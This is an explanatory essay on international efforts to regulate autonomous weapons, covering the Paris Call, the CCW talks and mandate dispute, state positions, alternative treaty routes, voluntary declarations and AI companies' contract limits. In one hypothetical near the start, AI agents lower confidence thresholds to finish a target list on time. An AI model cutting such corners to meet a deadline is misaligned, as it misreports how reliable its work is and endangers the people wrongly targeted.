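A smaller group also promised to share warnings. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate". The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

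Alerts like these would do little for two navies in a strait, since neither the American nor the Chinese government has promised to send any. They could help with the general-purpose models that armies use in their headquarters. If one company found that its agents lowered confidence thresholds to complete a target list on time, an alert could lead other companies to look for the same fault in theirs. An alert has to arrive before the fault causes another accident, but the Paris Call sets no deadlines, so a company could keep its promise by sending the alert months later.

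## Why states resist binding limits, and the alternatives to a consensus treaty

The Paris Call contains no deadlines or common limits, so its signers gave up little. A treaty that capped the number of autonomous attacks or opened strike records to inspectors would require armies to give up something they value. Several governments with advanced weapons have therefore resisted such a treaty, even though none of them wants a weapon that attacks the wrong target.

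### When states have accepted limits

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a CNAS study by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, looks for patterns in past attempts at arms control, including many that failed. Scharre and Lamberth argue that governments want a limit when a weapon's military value seems low compared with its horribleness, which can mean needless suffering, indiscriminate harm, or a danger to social or military stability. Even a limit that governments want can fail, depending on how clearly it marks what is forbidden, whether states can comply, whether others can verify that they do, and how many states have to take part.

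The Second World War shows why clarity and the ability to comply matter. Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas but never used it against each other in battle. "No gas" is a simple rule, and any use would have been obvious. The two governments also held back at first from bombing each other's capitals. Then, on the night of 24 August 1940, German bombers hit central London, apparently by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and two weeks later Germany began its mass attacks on London. The mistake was not the only cause of this escalation, but it shows that a government's forces can break a limit the government intends to keep. A munition with learned software could do the same without any pilot error.

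Autonomous weapons meet few of Scharre and Lamberth's conditions. They have high military value, especially under jamming. The idea of a machine choosing whom to kill horrifies many people, but the wounds are the same as those from a piloted drone, so pictures of the victims don't have the effect that pictures of gas victims had. The expert group took years to agree on a characterization, and its exception for targets that people have chosen leaves the boundary unclear. Inspectors can check very little about software. Small drones are so easy to build that dozens of states would have to take part.

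Narrower rules, such as a promise between two navies that their uncrewed boats will not fire first, do better by the same conditions.

### Unreliable weapons and the fear of falling behind

Commanders have their own reasons to dislike unpredictable weapons, which may waste ammunition or kill friendly troops. But testing takes time, and a rival may use that time to get ahead. Suppose two armies must each decide whether to test new targeting software for six months or field it at once. The table shows one army's results, where higher numbers are better.

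| | Rival tests first | Rival fields at once |
|---|---|---|
| Army tests first | 3 | 1 |
| Army fields at once | 4 | 2 |

Whatever its rival does, the army gains a point by fielding the software immediately instead of testing it first. The rival reasons the same way, so each ends up with 2 points when both could have had 3 by testing. An agreement to test could get each of them 3 points, but each would have to notice quickly if the other broke it. An army that cheats gains one point per period until its rival notices and stops testing too. After that, it loses one point per period compared with keeping the agreement. If the rival takes five periods to notice, the cheater gains five points before it starts to lose any. Outsiders can rarely see how long an army has tested its software, so a promise to test would be weak without a way to verify it.

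No treaty is necessary if faults do enough harm to the army that owns the weapon. If fielding untested software loses an army another 1.5 points through lost equipment and dead soldiers, the bottom row becomes 2.5 and 0.5, and testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A treaty is therefore most useful for faults that mainly harm other people. The table leaves out that harm because the army does not suffer it.

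War makes it more valuable to field weapons quickly. An army that is losing ground may reasonably accept a drone that fails one time in five if a reliable one would arrive only after the front has collapsed. If states agree on testing rules in peacetime, those rules would need to be ones that an army could still follow in wartime.

### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty argue that the law of war already covers these weapons, a position Al-Monitor (2026) attributes to Russia and the United States. The law already bars armies from attacking civilians with any weapon, so a special rule for autonomous weapons might add nothing, or might even be read as allowing whatever it leaves out.

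States that resist binding limits also argue that the technology could save civilians. In 2018 the United States gave the expert group a working paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy, such as munitions that disarm themselves and software that helps commanders notice civilians. An uncrewed vehicle can also wait before shooting at a figure in a doorway, because it has no crew to be killed if the figure is armed. According to the transcript of 8 September in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that these weapons could significantly reduce harm, and that Russia did not see "any convincing arguments" for new restrictions.

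A ban would lead to more deaths if tired crews attacked the wrong object in 3 of 100 cases and software did so in 1 of 100. In 10,000 attacks, the crews would make 300 errors and the software 100. But autonomy also makes attacks cheaper, because an army no longer needs a pilot for each drone. If the army carried out 30,000 attacks instead of 10,000, the software would also make 300 errors, and the benefit would be gone. Armies publish too little about their errors for anyone to say which case is closer to the truth. The argument from accuracy also counts only against a complete ban, because rules that required tests or capped the number of attacks would still let an army use software that was more accurate than its crews.

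Supporters of a treaty reply that general rules leave too much open. Austria's delegate warned the same meeting against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". One army may think the duty to take precautions requires tests over ports, while another thinks a desert range is enough, and existing law has no body to settle the matter before the weapons are used. Existing law also mostly judges people by what they expected or should have expected, so it does little when a fault surprises everybody. Caps, operational logs and repeated reviews would help in that case, but no general rule of the law of war clearly requires them.

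The American delegate partly supported this reply. He said the expert group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons, and when and how states should review modified ones, which implies that existing law doesn't already answer those questions. The United States and the treaty's supporters therefore agree that armies need more detailed guidance, but disagree about whether it should be binding.

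### The September agreement

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026. In March its chair, In den Bosch, told Reuters that with further delay "we will be overtaken by technological developments" (Al-Monitor). On 4 September, the last day of talks, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that US and Russian opposition had put an agreement in doubt. That evening In den Bosch "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline without officially ending. The group adopted its report by consensus early on Saturday, though the official date is Friday.

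To get consensus, the group dropped several of the provisions that dealt most directly with unforeseen behaviour. According to the United Nations transcript of 8 September, Brazil regretted that the references to reliability, predictability and traceability were lost. Norway said the group had not kept the requirement that a person authorise material changes to a weapon's mission parameters. Ireland was disappointed that legal reviews of modified systems had been dropped, and France listed those reviews among the subjects that still needed work.

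The ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit also seems to have been dropped. Brazil said the final version did not recognise that ban, and the ICRC said a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons had not been kept. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye had still listed a paragraph 32 among the "must" provisions. Either the paragraph changed that night, or its last version was too general for Brazil and the ICRC to regard it as the same rule.

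The report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, how the work should continue.

### What the main states wanted

The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law to these weapons. Its delegate did not mention a binding treaty. American governments of both parties have preferred voluntary rules. In 2021, under President Biden, an American official told a meeting in Geneva that the best way forward was a "non-binding code of conduct", SpaceWar reported. The Trump administration went further in October 2025, when it voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that the United States had previously supported. It warned of "a global governance regime" that would centralise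 control over the technology, according to Just Security.

Russia wanted a new mandate for the expert group, but only as a forum for discussion. Its delegate called the convention the best possible place for the subject and said that moving the talks elsewhere would be counterproductive. Keeping them there benefits Russia because the consensus rule lets it block any proposal.

China's position is more open. Its delegate said that China supported new rules for emerging technologies and expected a "mutually acceptable" mandate, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as, among other things, impossible to stop once started and able to teach themselves abilities beyond what people expected. Such a ban would address a real danger, but China would give up very little, because hardly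 any weapon now in service fits the description.

Israel's delegate stressed that the September outcome did not prejudge the nature of any future instrument, and offered to continue the "constructive discussion". India wanted the group to keep deliberating, warned against stigmatising new technologies and pointed out that states face different threats. Neither statement rejected a treaty outright or asked for one. But Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, named both countries among the key opponents of negotiations, along with the United States and Russia, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

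Türkiye was the most explicit. Its delegate said shortly before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument, or even a step towards one. Türkiye also insisted that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data. It exports armed drones to many countries, so it has commercial as well as military reasons to keep that information secret.

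Pakistan took the opposite side. It had called for a ban in 2013, before the talks in Geneva began. Its rival India is larger and richer, and a limit on an expensive new kind of competition would probably benefit the side with less to spend.

Pakistan's view was closer to that of most members. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). A year later Brazil spoke for 47, and Algeria made a similar statement for the convention's African members. Ireland said that together these states were a majority, but they did not agree on everything. Brazil and Ireland wanted a new protocol, while Norway and Switzerland would also accept a mix of binding rules and guidelines. France preferred negotiations but offered to look for a mandate that everyone could accept. Singapore also hoped for binding rules but said a premature treaty would hardly be effective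 if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Review Conference opened on 16 November with a dispute about who could speak. Russia objected to the rights of observers, who include the ICRC and campaign groups. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that this disrupted the first day. Russia had raised the issue in September, when, according to the United Nations transcript, it accepted the rules of procedure for the preparatory meeting only on the understanding that observers would keep to their specialities and not accuse states of anything.

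Løvold gives the most detailed public account of the following days. He works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, and much of the bargaining was private, so his account of motives needs some caution. On Tuesday Pakistan said the conference faced "one defining decision" on which the convention's credibility depended. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

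By Thursday evening, delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". The protocol's purpose had shrunk to clarifying or codifying existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", but few delegates seemed to know what that was. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

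The majority then gave way in stages. Instead of a protocol, it accepted an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

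According to Jurist, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The change of verb probably matters less than the headlines suggested. A group that elaborates an instrument still has to write a text, and the version with "negotiate" also required consensus, so Russia could have blocked the result anyway. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" may do more damage, because those words would have given the instrument some minimum content. Without them, the group could fulfil its mandate with a list of good practices. The mandate still leaves room for the provisions dropped in September, since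 France, Norway and even the United States named some of them as unfinished work.

### Other ways to make a treaty

States that want binding rules sooner have several other routes, and they can also use voluntary measures, including the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which governments have held since 2023. The table compares what each option could do when a weapon behaves in a way nobody foresaw.

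| Route | Possible protection against unforeseen behaviour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus instrument by 2028 | Testing and review duties that all the main military powers accept | Any member can weaken or block it |
| Treaty by majority vote or outside the UN | Caps on attacks, sealed records, compulsory investigations, compensation | Probably not binding on the largest armies |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Ability to shut down a misbehaving system, monitoring of systems that learn | Voluntary, and its sponsor has lost interest |
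| REAIM summits | Shared advice on testing and control | Leading powers did not sign in 2026 |
| Limits in company contracts | Keeping an unreliable model out of weapons | The army can change supplier |

Article 8 offers a route to a new protocol within the CCW. The UN must call a conference if a majority of the 128 members, at least 65, agrees. Jurist cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that support or are open to negotiating a binding instrument. Panama and Palestine both raised the Article 8 option in September, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) had recommended a procedural route in August in case consensus failed. But Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore probably convene the conference without Russia's agreement, but might not be able to adopt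 a protocol without it.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can stop it. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. The treaty's supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. A resolution on autonomous weapons had similar support there in 2025, when 156 states backed its call to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation". But a government can vote for such a resolution without accepting any limits, whereas the states that sold arms in 2013 were presented with a complete treaty. For autonomous weapons, the General Assembly would first have to organise the negotiations.

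States can also negotiate outside the UN, as they did on landmines. In 1996 the members of the CCW tightened its mine protocol but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban, and 122 of them signed it fourteen months later, in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. The ban still changed the behaviour of some states that did not join. Trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used them for decades.

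The landmine ban also shows how a treaty without the main powers can weaken. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would leave because they feared Russia, which was free to use mines. A state that gave up autonomous drones while its neighbour kept them would feel the same pressure, probably sooner, because drones are more useful than mines in most battles.

A treaty among willing states could address unforeseen behaviour with stronger rules than a consensus text is likely to contain, such as a cap on the total number of attacks in an operation or compensation without proof of fault. It could also restore everything the expert group dropped in September. The treaty could affect manufacturers in countries that didn't join. If forty members bought only munitions with locked mission parameters and a record of each flight, a Turkish or American maker might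 build those features into every munition it sold, because two production lines cost more than one. An army outside the treaty could still ask for the features to be switched off.

Some states that want rules also fear that a second set of talks would weaken the first. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the subject out of the convention, and South Korea and India warned of competing sets of rules. In early 2026, the political scientist Michael Horowitz warned that UN talks on binding rules could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities", as quoted in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* from CIGI, a Canadian research institute. That risk is greater in talks that the main military powers do not attend, since their engineers and officers know the most about how these weapons fail.

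### Voluntary declarations

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. About 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration is not binding, but it seems to address unforeseen behaviour more directly than the adopted elements do. Under it, states should be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". Armed forces should test systems for defined uses throughout the systems' service life, and should monitor any that keep learning to ensure that their critical safety features have not degraded.

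These duties are sensible, and the one on learning systems covers a problem that a single test before use would miss. But a loitering munition may show its unintended behaviour only in its last few seconds, when it is too late to deactivate it. Members don't have to report whether they follow the declaration, and no organisation verifies that they do.

A voluntary declaration also depends heavily on the government that promotes it. Under Biden, the United States held meetings where the endorsing states compared their practices. Just Security argues that the Trump administration has no interest in building international norms or helping other states carry out the principles of responsible AI. The text can still guide an army that wants to use it, but it has lost much of its value for persuading other armies to adopt it.

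The REAIM summits have followed a similar course. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. CIGI reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those that refused.

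Separate UN talks in Geneva in 2026 covered military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that ideas ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed any binding measure, and participants agreed on little except that further talks would be useful.

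Unlike in treaty talks, officers in a voluntary forum can discuss a fault they have found without admitting to a breach, because the forum imposes no binding obligations. But allies are the most likely to be this candid, and they can share warnings without a summit.

### Limits set by AI companies

A company that supplies an army with AI can write limits into the contract. When the Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude, Anthropic wrote in a ban on using it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

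Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in February, arguing that the best current models were "simply not reliable enough" for the task. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical for national defence. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which could also keep military contractors from using those products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, and said the agreement kept people responsible for the use of force.

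The Pentagon had a serious argument. An elected government answers to voters for its wars, so it would be strange for a private supplier to decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Commanders also cannot rely on software in their plans if its maker might withdraw it. But Amodei's objection was about reliability, and a model's maker usually knows more than its customers about how it fails. His objection resembles an aircraft manufacturer's warning against flying in ice, which would not be political interference.

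Such limits are a weak substitute for a treaty. They bind one company's customers only while those customers want its product, and the Pentagon had another supplier the same day. A company can also drop its own limits, as Google did in February 2025 when it abandoned its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Once a model runs on a classified military network, its maker may be unable to see how people use it. An army can also train the small recognition model used in a munition without any large AI company.

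Contracts could do more about unforeseen behaviour if they covered sharing information as well as how the model is used. A contract could require the company to tell the army within a day about any serious fault it found in the model, and require the army to report strange behaviour to the company. Neither side would have to give up control over military decisions. If another army or branch used the same model, the company could also pass on the warning without revealing its source.

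### How to keep a treaty current

A treaty on software could be out of date before it enters into force. Negotiators can reduce this risk by writing the main duties in general terms. The 1972 ban on biological weapons covers disease agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applied to genetically engineered germs without any amendment. Similarly, a rule that an army must be able to limit a weapon's effects would be less likely to become outdated than a rule on neural networks.

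An army can't work out from general wording which tests to run, so a treaty also needs detailed rules that its members can update. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists controlled chemicals in an annex that members can change without each parliament ratifying the change, and a board of independent scientists advises the organisation that runs the convention. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, members agreed in November 2019 to add that family of poisons, and the change took effect in June 2020. That was quick for an arms control treaty, but an army that updates its drones' software every two weeks would have installed almost 60 versions in those 27 months. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) holds review conferences about every five years, and the same army would install about 130 versions between them.

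An annex therefore cannot keep up with particular versions of software and should not try to. It could instead list the conditions in which armies must test, such as smoke, jamming, ports and convoys, together with the number of trials and the format of their records, all of which change more slowly. If several armies reported that their munitions mistook harbour radars for military ones, a technical body could add harbours to the list within months, and every later version of the software would have to pass that test. The body would not have to name the armies or their weapons, although an enemy might still guess from the new test that some munitions had a weakness near ports.

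Several states have proposed parts of such a system. According to the United Nations transcript of 7 September, Sri Lanka wanted formal review checkpoints every year until 2031 and a way to monitor new military uses of AI. Panama asked for a separate agenda item on science and technology, and Austria promised a paper on new trends in weapons. The technical subgroups suggested by the United States, together with voluntary exchanges about how armies apply the law, could supply much of the expertise. India wanted a forum where states compare how they carry out the agreed elements at home.

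Whether an agreement on these weapons works will depend on who can block changes to it. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate their export controls on arms and sensitive technology, updates its lists by consensus. Russia has reportedly blocked many updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and some other members have introduced matching controls on their own. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a better method. Its members can vote to speed up the removal of a chemical it already covers, and the decision binds all of them if it wins two-thirds of the vote, with majorities among both richer and poorer countries. They have tightened the schedules several times, in practice by consensus, perhaps partly because a state that holds out knows it could lose a vote. Adding a new chemical is harder, because the change applies only to states that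 ratify it.

States could divide a treaty on autonomous weapons in the same way, so that a qualified majority could add test conditions or change the form of a report, while a new ban or a lower cap on attacks would bind only the states that ratified it. Governments that fear being outvoted might find this easier to accept, because the majority could require more testing but could not ban a weapon. Russia and Türkiye would probably object even to that, since both want states to decide such matters for themselves. The alternative is to let each state reject a new test by giving notice within, say, 90 days. A state that did so would stay in the treaty, and the other members would at least know which test its weapons had not passed.
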